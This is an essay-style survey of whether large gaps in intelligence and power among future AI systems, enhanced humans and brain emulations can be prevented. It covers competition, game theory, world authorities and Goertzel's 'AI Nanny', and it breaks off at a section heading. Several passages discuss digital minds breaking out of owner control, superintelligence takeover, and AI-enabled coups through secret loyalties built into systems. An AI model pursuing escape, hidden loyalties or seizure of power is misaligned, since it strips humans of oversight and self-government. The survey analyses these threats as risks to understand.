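# Whether large differences in intelligence and power among future minds can be prevented

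## How future minds could come to differ far more than people do now

Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the abilities nearly all of them share. Artificial intelligence (AI), enhancement of the human brain and the emulation of brains on computers could each produce minds that differ far more than any two people do today, and differences in power might follow. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether competition and economic incentives make that outcome unavoidable. Here, "mind" means any system that pursues goals by reasoning, whether a person, an AI system or an emulated brain, and does not imply consciousness.

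Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued in a short 2011 conference talk, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, that natural humans all have roughly the same intelligence, and that AI and enhancement would end this. People share the same daily skills, he reasoned, and a speaker of one language can learn another. His 2008 essay, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, had used chess as evidence for this rough equality. Computers had by then matched the skill that sets Garry Kasparov apart from other people, but were still far from matching the skills of language and movement that he shares with everybody. Hibbard's reasoning implies that the differences between a champion and his neighbour are small compared with what they have in common. Computers have since learned to converse, but only long after they mastered chess, so the order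 still supports the inference.

People are far from equal in what they achieve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that researchers vary only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the exceptional ones can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This makes Hibbard's prospect more serious, because if modest differences between brains can go with very large differences in results, large differences between minds might go with even larger differences in results.

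### Wealth, intelligence and exclusion

Nobody can buy a better mind at present, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) attributes a good one to genetic luck, with some help from good habits. Once people manufacture minds, Hibbard expects minds to vary as other manufactured things do, and the largest trucks, ships and buildings are orders of magnitude larger than the average. In his account, a person's intelligence would then depend on how large a brain that person could afford. Because wealth depends on intelligence, each gain would help to pay for the next. Some people already hold nearly a million times the wealth of an average person.

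The loop between wealth and intelligence continues only if people can keep using extra money to buy more intelligence, and keep using that intelligence to earn enough to buy more. Hibbard asserts that both conditions hold. The returns at each step determine how fast the loop runs and whether it stalls.

Hibbard worries less about wealth than about who takes part in decisions. In 2008 he wrote that humans evolved to know roughly 200 other people well, whereas a large enough machine could know billions, and two such machines could discuss a whole economy in terms that would be meaningless to an ordinary person. The most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, and would then leave ordinary people out of important decisions, as adults now leave out children. Because the law already treats children and people with some mental impairments differently, Hibbard thought unequal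 intelligence would "certainly" lead to unequal legal rights.

"Certainly" is too strong, because voters already depend on experts whose work they cannot follow, and they keep some control by choosing, questioning and dismissing those who employ the experts. Less intelligent people would be excluded if nobody could check what the more intelligent party reported, or if that party no longer needed anyone's consent. Hibbard later proposed a remedy along these lines, in which the law would treat the developers of advanced AI as agents of all humanity and oblige them to work in the open. He thought the most likely future was a fairly gentle one, in which people of average intelligence could not compete but the most intelligent would meet their physical needs out of compassion. He feared an alliance between superior machines and corruptible, powerful humans more than machines acting alone.

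### Intelligence, power and three kinds of gap

Intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems and reach goals in many settings, while power is the ability to change what happens, including what happens to others. Sotala (2012) makes nearly the same distinction in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He writes that intelligence comes from mental faculties, while what he calls "optimization power" also depends on an agent's allies and resources.

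Today's large differences in wealth show that power can be very unequal among people with much the same minds. A digital mind, one that runs on computers, might outthink the owner of its machine at every task and still have no say in whether it keeps running. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that an owner could imprison such a mind, copy it against its will or destroy it without anyone outside noticing. This control may not last, since a sufficiently able mind might persuade, trade or break its way out.

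Large differences in intelligence or power can arise between several kinds of party. The most discussed is the gap between people and AI systems. A gap can also open between people, or firms, with different access to AI and enhancement, even if no AI has goals of its own. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), describes a mild form in which machines become better substitutes for human labour, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on those who control the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a severe form, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. States can also diverge if data centres and chip factories are concentrated in a few of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want this infrastructure distributed across democratic countries,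 with access to the best AI open to many parties within and across borders.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Almost anyone could then afford today's AI abilities, which would help a patient or a student but would be much less useful to a firm or an army whose rival had the newest system.

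Narrowing one gap can widen another. A government that reserved the best models for itself might keep its citizens equal to one another while increasing its own advantage over them and over neighbouring countries. If every household had an equally good superintelligent assistant, households would be equal to one another but less capable than their assistants.

### Three routes to unequal minds

AI research is the route furthest along. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends, in hardware per dollar (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), and find that "effective compute" grows about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run near the frontier of capability grows about 25-fold a year, while total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Capability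 could grow faster still if AI systems took over building better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. These are extrapolations, and Genewein and colleagues say only that continued acceleration cannot be ruled out. They have in mind a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, which is far beyond the range of human variation.

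Biological enhancement means raising a person's abilities above their natural level by genetic, medical or technical means. Hibbard saw early steps toward it in experiments that connect electronics directly to nerve cells. Sotala cites research on artificial replacements for parts of the brain and suggests it could lead to implants that gradually take over functions of the cortex. Biology limits how fast enhancement can proceed. A child with improved genes would still need nine months in the womb and, if Sotala's figure for ordinary children holds, close to two or three decades before starting productive work. In the near term, enhancement seems more likely to open gaps between people than to close the gap between people and machines.

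Brain emulation would produce a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers writes that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, humans will probably have to give up the biological brain, either by replacing it part by part or by scanning it into a computer and enhancing the result. Nobody knows how much computing this would take. The estimate that Sotala reports runs from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, a ten-million-fold range. Experts do not generally regard emulation as impossible. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), most participants leaned towards thinking that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and the supporting considerations included emulation. A disparity in intelligence or power requires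 only that emulations think and act like people, which is a weaker condition than having subjective experience.

### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

AI systems and emulated brains are both digital minds, and much of their potential advantage comes from being software. The clearest example is that anyone with the hardware can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, and can pause, store or restart the copies as demand changes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that population changes that take humans several centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A digital population could outweigh a human one by numbers alone, even if none of its members were cleverer than a person.

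Digital minds can also run faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that, with enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Small margins count too: by Sotala's reckoning, a mind with a 10 per cent advantage in speed gains more than an extra month of thinking each year. More hardware does not always mean more speed, however. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

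1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*),

a rule known as Amdahl's law. With *f* at 0.9, a thousand processors make the task slightly less than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth must still run step by step. The spare processors could instead let the mind consider more possibilities at once.

Editing minds is more speculative. A digital mind, or its owner, could try a change on thousands of copies, test them over a long period and delete those that came out worse. Sotala expects editing to be easier for AI systems, which engineers can design to be understood, than for emulations, which would inherit the brain's tangled structure. One risk of changing motives is that a mind might alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals.

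Identical AI systems can also pool what they learn by directly sharing the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings, so one copy's learning can improve them all. A person must put what they have learned into words, and the listener must work out what they meant. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of another agent's experience is sometimes not enough to learn how to make that agent's decisions.

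All these advantages grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap between humans and AI systems to widen as computers improve, even though people benefit from better computers too. They also argue that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because it would still face physical limits and problems too complex for any computer.

### What there is to prevent

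People who want to prevent disparities may have any of three aims. They may want to prevent any large gap from opening, to stop an existing gap from growing, or to keep a gap in intelligence from becoming domination, even if the gap grows. Campaign finance law is an example of the third aim applied to money, since it lets billionaires keep their fortunes but limits what those fortunes can buy in an election.

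Confusing the aims leads to bad arguments, because proof that nobody can stop the first gap from opening would not show that domination must follow. Hibbard's position depends on separating them. He thought a permanent ban on the technology was impossible, but in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) he had already called for regulating the motives of intelligent machines to preserve the trend towards social equality. A measure can also serve one aim and undermine another. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, which would protect them from abuse, but warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

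People also differ in why these differences concern them, and one reason is the threat to self-government. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either regulate the production of such minds or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Hibbard thinks intelligent weapons could let a small group rule without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. Another reason is safety, since digital minds with more power than humanity and very different goals could do great harm. Others object that such differences would be unfair, whatever the consequences.

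In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2021) set aside whether inequality is unjust in itself and examine its effects. They find good reasons to reduce income inequality in rich countries and suggest, more speculatively, that inequality could raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their evidence concerns incomes, so it applies to inequality among minds only by analogy. Someone who cares only about effects would not object to very unequal minds if everyone lived well and safely.

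There are five positions in the field on what can be done. The first is that competition makes large disparities unavoidable, because those who decline an advantage lose out to those who take it. The second relies on a single world authority, or singleton, strong enough to hold everyone to a limit. The third is that separate states could restrain themselves and each other through bans and agreed limits, set by law and treaty. The fourth is to let the technology advance but spread capability and ownership so widely that no person, firm or state gets far ahead. The fifth accepts that minds will be unequal and relies on common rules to let them live together without the stronger dominating the weaker.

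## The case that competition makes large disparities unavoidable

Competition can produce very unequal minds even if nobody wants them. Suppose a treatment or an AI system makes its users better at their work. A firm that declines it loses customers to firms that adopt it, and an army that declines it loses battles. Those who decline may be right about the drawbacks, but they have rivals who are willing to accept them, and over time most of those still in strong positions are adopters. Competition therefore selects against restraint, much as natural selection removes a trait that leaves its carriers with fewer offspring.

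### Selection among future minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), applied this reasoning to emulated brains. He imagined emulations that could buy individual mental skills from specialist suppliers. One of them might stop doing its own arithmetic and rent an arithmetic module, then rent a language module, and finally let an executive module run its affairs. More efficient emulations like this would outcompete those that kept doing the work themselves. Bostrom worried less about inequality than about the possibility that the surviving combinations of modules might not be conscious, or that the survivors might be conscious workers with no time for friendship, play or art.

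Bostrom also argued that present experience may be a poor guide. People today do not try to have as many descendants as they can; a man who wanted that would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Because human tastes formed under older conditions and humans reproduce slowly, the world economy has grown faster than the population, and average incomes have risen. Emulations could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom thought their numbers might double in days or less, faster than any economy could grow. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until emulations could no longer afford to make more copies, and an inefficient way of life would be hard to sustain.

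A group that is outcompeted may lose everything, or it may keep its property while its share of the world's wealth shrinks. In a hypothetical example of the second case, two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows at 2 per cent a year while the other's grows at 3 per cent. After a century the slower group is about seven times richer than it was but holds only 27 per cent of the total. After five centuries its share is below 1 per cent. This disparity can arise without conquest or theft, although Bostrom doubted that the slower group could protect its property forever.

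Bostrom argues that a single country could not stop selection by taxing or banning the practices it disliked. Selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", because countries that put output first would outperform those that did not. Governments that foresaw this might drop their restrictions long before they lost any ground. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* describes past cases in which one country adopted policies that stopped growth, while others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He concludes that only global control could hold selection back. He does not claim that the bad outcomes are likely, only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that they are unlikely.

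Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how the economist Robin Hanson extended this reasoning to colonists who spread through space without coordination. Colonists who spend resources on anything except settling more territory fall behind those who spend on nothing else, so agents whose main goal is to reproduce might eventually dominate the universe. Goals that no longer helped agents compete would fade, as feet did in whales. Hanson has called the present "the dream time", a brief period in which people are rich enough to do many things that do not help them compete.

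Allan Dafoe, a political scientist whose work Assadi cites, sees a more immediate pressure in military and economic rivalry. On his view, a society has real freedom in how it shapes a technology, but competition between states narrows that freedom, because states that adopt whatever strengthens their armies and economies gain on the rest. This helps explain why historians find many free choices when they study a single town or industry, even though the world as a whole still moves in one direction.

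All these arguments assume that holding back puts a country or group at a disadvantage against its rivals. If an enhancement raised test scores but left output and military strength unchanged, a country could decline it without risk. The pressure to compete is strongest when the advantage is large, is visible to rivals, and can be used to gain more of the same advantage.

### A two-actor game

Two rivals are enough to create the pressure, even without population growth or a long span of time. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to enhance, either by improving their citizens' abilities or by building stronger AI systems. The table gives illustrative results for each combination of choices. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

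| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A enhances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by enhancing and 3 by refraining. If B enhances, A gets 2 by enhancing and 1 by refraining. A therefore does better by enhancing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both enhance and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to refrain does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

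A penalty of more than 1 point on anyone who enhances would remove the dilemma. With a penalty of 1.5, enhancing alone yields 2.5 and enhancing together yields 0.5, so each side does better to refrain whatever the other does. If only the reward for a lone lead falls, say from 4 to 2.5, each side prefers to refrain if it trusts the other to refrain, and to enhance otherwise. The two states would then need reliable information about each other more than they would need penalties. There is also no dilemma if both sides gain from enhancing together. If joint enhancement were worth 3.5 each, both would enhance and neither would regret it. A treatment that prevented dementia might have payoffs like these.

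Protecting whoever refrains has the less welcome effect of making inequality stable. Suppose good defences raise the payoff for refraining alone from 1 to 2.5 and nothing else changes. A now prefers to refrain if B enhances, since it gets 2.5 instead of 2, but still prefers to enhance if B refrains. The stable outcomes are those in which one state enhances and gets 4 while the other refrains and gets 2.5. The weaker state is safe and reasonably content despite the inequality.

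Repetition can also sustain restraint. Suppose the two states play the original game every year, and each refrains until the other enhances, then enhances every year after that. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 point in every later year, so neither gains by breaking it if both value next year at least half as much as this one. This reasoning fails if a single year's lead could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world), because the other state could then no longer punish it. It also fails if enhancement can stay hidden until it is complete.

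### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi calls the outcome of such contests an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition covers both good and bad futures. It excludes compromises that leave every party a little dissatisfied, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

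The rise of agriculture is his main historical example. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, since nobody chose it. People with Stone Age technology had no way to choose for the whole species.

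Assadi considers three conditions in his model, any of which might prevent a repetition. A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes people do not want. Without one, states or other actors might still coordinate strongly enough to restrain themselves. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that groups often manage shared resources with no outside power to compel them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along by one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

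If coordination fails too, a strong defensive advantage might still suffice. When technology makes holding territory or assets much easier than seizing them, a group can ignore its competitors and survive. Before ocean navigation improved, some island hunter-gatherers, possibly including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, did not have to take up farming because farmers could not reach them.

Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent. Anyone who accepts this can calculate a minimum probability for such a future:

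P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures, but if the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, their product would be 0.252, or about one chance in four. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still do nothing about competition, or might not last. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. He would lower the figure to account for the chance that extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI comes first. If that chance were 10 per cent, the minimum would fall to about 0.23.

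Assadi infers that being very confident that humanity will choose its future requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in each condition can be enough. Someone who puts the probability of each of the three failures at 0.2 gets a product of 0.008, and so is more than 99 per cent confident that at least one condition will hold. But the failures probably go together, since a world too divided to form a government may also be too divided to coordinate. The second failure would then be likely given the first, and such a small product would be hard to defend.

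Critics could weaken the argument more by disputing the premise that an unchosen future is certain once all three conditions fail. Competition might be too weak to determine much, or might happen to favour things that people would have chosen anyway. If an unchosen future is only 80 per cent likely in that case, the same figures give a minimum of about 0.20.

### From an unchosen future to an unequal one

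Even if one accepts the figure of one in four, it is not the probability of large disparities. People could deliberately choose a very unequal future, for instance by letting a ruling group reserve the best enhancements for its own members. Competition could also lead to a future that nobody chose but in which the competitors are much alike. In the original game, both players end with 2, which is worse than they could have done but equal. Agriculture likewise made ways of life more similar, since almost everyone became a farmer.

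Competition often makes rivals alike because they all have to adopt what works. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from the theory that threatened states build up their strength, which requires an efficient bureaucracy to raise resources. Meiji Japan modernised its state and so became more like the powers that threatened it, while Qing China failed to modernise. Haym and Motin stress that states differ in how well they can modernise, so states facing the same threat may respond differently.

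Rivals can diverge widely even when they have access to the same invention, as they did with gunpowder. It originated in China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated the technology. Colonialism and the slave trade were among the consequences of that dominance. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed the technology further than anyone else. The paper models military rivalry as a tournament in which the contestants improve with practice, and it attributes the lag elsewhere in Eurasia to differences in politics and in the conditions of war.

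Another reason electricity helped some militaries more than others, according to *Engines of Power*, is that a military could take full advantage of it only if the civilian economy had the necessary talent, industry and infrastructure. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electrification more broadly, as Britain did. If AI follows this pattern, a state that obtains one powerful model will still lag behind a state with the engineers, power supply and industry to use such models widely.

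In these cases, the people of the competing states had roughly equal minds, and Japan could catch up partly because its officials could learn whatever foreign officials knew. Catching up might be harder if the advantage lay in the minds themselves, though it might also be easier, because those behind could copy software that its owner shared or failed to guard. We cannot tell from history which effect would be stronger.

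Competition can also make the owners of capital much richer than everyone else. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a world that no single agent controls, in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and the law protects property well. Wages fall to about the price of the machines, possibly below what a person needs to live. All income then goes to the owners of capital, including AI, who become very rich. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the guide quotes in reply, expects smart machines to go on making some workers more valuable, but he also thinks people who are very good at working with machines will earn much more than the rest. Both accounts predict large differences in wealth, though the owners' wealth depends on property and tax laws that a society could change.

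Selection does not always reward intelligence. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, have grown despite many defections because, as Bostrom notes, the average Hutterite woman gives birth to nine children, not because they reason better than others. Bostrom also allows that a market in rented mental skills might have room for agents simpler than a human mind as well as for vast colonies of modules. Competition would favour whatever spread or produced most cheaply, and for many tasks a narrow, obedient system might be cheaper than a brilliant one.

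The fact that nobody chooses an outcome therefore only partly supports the conclusion that it will be unequal. Competition tends to narrow the gaps between rivals who are able and willing to adopt the same methods, and to widen the gap between them and everyone else. Hunter-gatherers who survived beside farming civilisations, for example, could keep their customs only where farmers could not reach the land or did not want it. The size of the gap depends on how many parties can keep competing, which competition alone does not determine.

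### Why the pressure may be weaker than it looks

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and pollution from fossil fuels leads to lost working hours and more medical care. A rich country can evidently refuse a useful technology for decades and stay rich and independent. Political constitutions and features of the world religions have also lasted for generations without any obvious competitive benefit.

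Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth might then bring incomes back to subsistence. Among biological humans this could take a very long time, and falling birth rates may delay it further. Emulations that could double their numbers in days might reach the limit almost at once. How reassuring the present is therefore depends on whether future societies limit the copying of digital minds.

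Rapid technological change also weakens selection among institutions. An institution that suits one level of technology needs time to spread before the next level makes it useless, and in recent centuries it has rarely had that time. Assadi recalls the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a problem only because wars change. The pace at which countries adopt new technology also varies. *Technological Change and the International System* plots more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty technologies over two centuries, and adoption came in waves even after allowing for differences between countries and technologies. Steady pressure to adopt would not by itself produce waves, but slumps and wars could cause them as easily as changes in rivalry could.

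Selection may gain strength again if technology stops advancing, because a practice that brings an advantage would then have unlimited time to spread. Selection could also strengthen while technology is still advancing quickly, if competitors multiply faster than the technology changes. An owner could replace a population of digital minds with a more productive version overnight, whereas a firm takes years to grow or fail. A government that expects to lose can also copy its rival's policy before selection takes effect.

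AI might also help rivals coordinate, which would make a chosen future easier to reach. Assadi considers two obstacles that stop even rational parties from striking bargains. One is private information, since a state may be unable to prove its strength without revealing something that weakens it. The other is that parties cannot bind their future selves. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The weaker country has no assurance that its rival, now richer, will not make new demands.

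Technology could reduce both obstacles. AI assistants might handle negotiations too complex for the people they represent, and reliable lie detection would let leaders prove their resolve. Treaty partners could deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheated, or jointly build robots designed to enforce the agreement. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because if those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about their own future behaviour from their code than a person learns from a brain scan.

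A 2015 programming contest gives some support to his doubts. Entrants had to write nuclear disarmament inspection software that cheated but looked honest to expert readers. The winning program altered the number of bytes under analysis, so that an object with a very small amount of fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. One of Assadi's colleagues noted that the trick might have failed in a stricter programming language, though stricter languages do not rule out every deception.

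Greater wealth might make bargains more attractive even without better technology for enforcing them. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that although a richer neighbour is a more tempting target, a richer attacker cares less about each additional dollar, and that this second effect is stronger. In the two-actor game, this would shrink the advantage of a payoff of 4 over a payoff of 3, and might reverse it once the actors account for the risk of conflict. But the argument relies on human psychology. Minds designed, or selected by competition, to want unlimited resources would not care less about additional resources as they grew richer.

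Coordination can leave some agents out. Bostrom thought that in a general struggle for resources, some less efficient agents might survive by joining the winning coalition, particularly if advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance. The less efficient agents' safety would depend on having something to offer while the outcome was still in doubt. The strongest parties could equally use better means of agreement to end the rivalry among themselves and keep their lead over everyone else.

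## The case for a single world authority

If competition between independent powers rewards whoever accepts the drawbacks of a new advantage, one remedy is a single power at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would have potential rivals.

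Bostrom's examples of agencies that could fit this definition include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and an emulated person who had become superintelligent and taken over the world. He also allows for a singleton without a government. A moral code could tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could check who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everyone might join. If the code then coordinated behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom would count it as a singleton.

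Any singleton could solve coordination problems that separate powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races and wasteful competition to settle space. A singleton could still contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and it could stay so far in the background that people hardly noticed it.

Bostrom counts extreme inequality among these problems. A state or small group that reached superintelligence first might harm everyone else or take enormous resources, and might become a singleton by doing so. A singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This argument is strongest if the race is likely to have one outright winner, because the world would then get a single authority anyway. If several competitors are likely to stay close together, the world could avoid having a single authority.

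Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton, a single supreme power, will eventually form. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, although wider use of cryptography could make centralised control harder. A catastrophe could also speed up the trend, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the trend has not yet produced anything close to a singleton. Neither the League nor the UN could disarm a great power against its will, and the break-up of empires since 1945 has created many new sovereign states.

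### How a singleton could limit disparities

A single world authority, or singleton, could forbid some kinds of mind, change which traits give minds a competitive advantage, or redistribute what minds own. Bostrom discusses these methods as ways to protect minds whose lives are worth living from more efficient competitors that lack such lives. The same methods could be used against minds that became too intelligent or powerful.

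Bans would work best against accidental changes. Emulations, for instance, could check each copy against the original before running it. But learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental skills could still produce minds nobody foresaw. To rule these out, an authority might have to forbid enhancement, individual experiments and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable. He would use bans only as a supplement, for example against powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

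Taxes and subsidies would be less rigid. In Bostrom's scenario of emulations that rent their mental skills, an authority could tax the renting and subsidise minds that kept their abilities together, deliberately changing which way of life spreads fastest. Emulations would still rent skills where the benefit was greatest, and the authority could set the tax high enough for the subsidised minds to thrive.

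The earlier example of two equally rich groups, growing at 2 and 3 per cent a year, shows what this might cost. If an authority moved 0.5 per cent of the faster group's wealth to the slower group each year, both would grow at 2.5 per cent and stay equal, provided the levy did not discourage the faster group. A country with this policy and an equally rich rival growing at 3 per cent would hold about 38 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and 8 per cent after five centuries. A singleton has no rival, so it could accept slower growth without falling behind anyone.

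Redistributing money would not make minds equally intelligent. A much more intelligent group might keep its influence after losing its extra wealth, because it could still plan better than the officials who taxed it. To reduce differences in intelligence, the authority would have to tax or ration computing power and enhancements.

Bostrom doubts that markets could do this alone. Powerful minds might steal from weaker ones or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. People might also fail to pay for an outcome they all want. If a million people hoped that minds with worthwhile lives would survive into the distant future, each might spend nothing because one contribution would make almost no difference.

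However, he wants to maximise the total resources held by minds with worthwhile lives, not to make minds equal. He would accept a fall in these minds' share of resources if their total rose. A singleton with this aim could therefore permit very large disparities, and anyone who wanted to prevent them would have to give it a different goal.

### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a singleton that would rule for a fixed time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he imagines an AI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. He calls it "mildly superhuman" because he is comparing it with AI that could improve itself without limit. It would be meant to delay the Singularity, his term for a transformation of the world by runaway technological progress, until people understood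 how to make it go well.

The Nanny would block any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its goals, presumably including rival AI systems of similar power. Its designers would also give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Work to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods would continue. Goertzel's list of goals does not limit human enhancement as such, so people might still become very unequal as long as none of them endangered the Nanny.

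Within 200 years the Nanny would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admits that 200 is "somewhat arbitrary". If people had not solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the Nanny again. If they solved them after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, also considers a version that would hold back the Singularity forever.

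Goertzel assumes that nobody can, in practice, halt technological progress. As technology advances, he argues, small groups will be able to do more damage with fewer resources and will be harder to monitor. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity. He finds the idea odious, but compares it to government, which he considers odious but necessary.

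Critics dispute that a Nanny would be easier to build. According to the online reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence with reliably friendly goals. Goertzel answers that a system keeps its goals more easily if it does not radically rewrite itself. This makes good goals less likely to change later, but the designers would still have to choose the right goals and make sure the system had them.

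Goertzel accepts that the builders could give the Nanny the wrong goals. He would instruct it to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He answers only "Oops" to an imagined critic who asks what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

### The greater disparity

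An authority can hold everyone to a limit only if it is stronger than any person, firm or state that might want to exceed the limit, and stronger than any likely alliance of them. Preventing large disparities in this way therefore requires a disparity of power greater than any the authority permits. Goertzel's proposal includes such a disparity. To explain how the Nanny would recognise a dangerous invention, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. People might remain roughly equal to one another, but only if a far more intelligent and powerful mind supervised them.

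Defenders of a world authority can reply that every working state is already far stronger than any of its citizens. Most citizens see no need to abolish this disparity, because they can replace the people who direct the police and the army. This is a good defence of a democratic world republic whose officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, but not of an authority that a few people control or a machine that nobody can replace.

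Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would remove the protections that come from having many separate states. When a single state adopts a ruinous system today, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it. Reformers can also point to more successful societies as models. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger, but a bad one would have little reason to preserve them. Bostrom adds that the burden of extra bureaucracy could outweigh the benefits of coordination, and that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous if its opponents were powerful.

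AI could also make it easier for a small group to seize such an authority. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. A head of government might command systems loyal to him personally. A developer might build secret loyalties into systems that an army later relied on. Or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for planning, weapons design or hacking.

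Any of this could happen within one country, but it would be worse under a world authority, because whoever captured that authority would control the whole world and no foreign government would remain to shelter opponents.

Goertzel considers the possibility that the Nanny's developers might secretly make it obey only them. He suggests they might be deterred by the risk that people who suspected this would capture and torture them to get the password. This threat would deter them much less once the Nanny was running, because the Nanny could protect them. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is more promising, but it would still need inspectors who could detect a hidden loyalty in a trained AI system.

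### Why such an authority might never end

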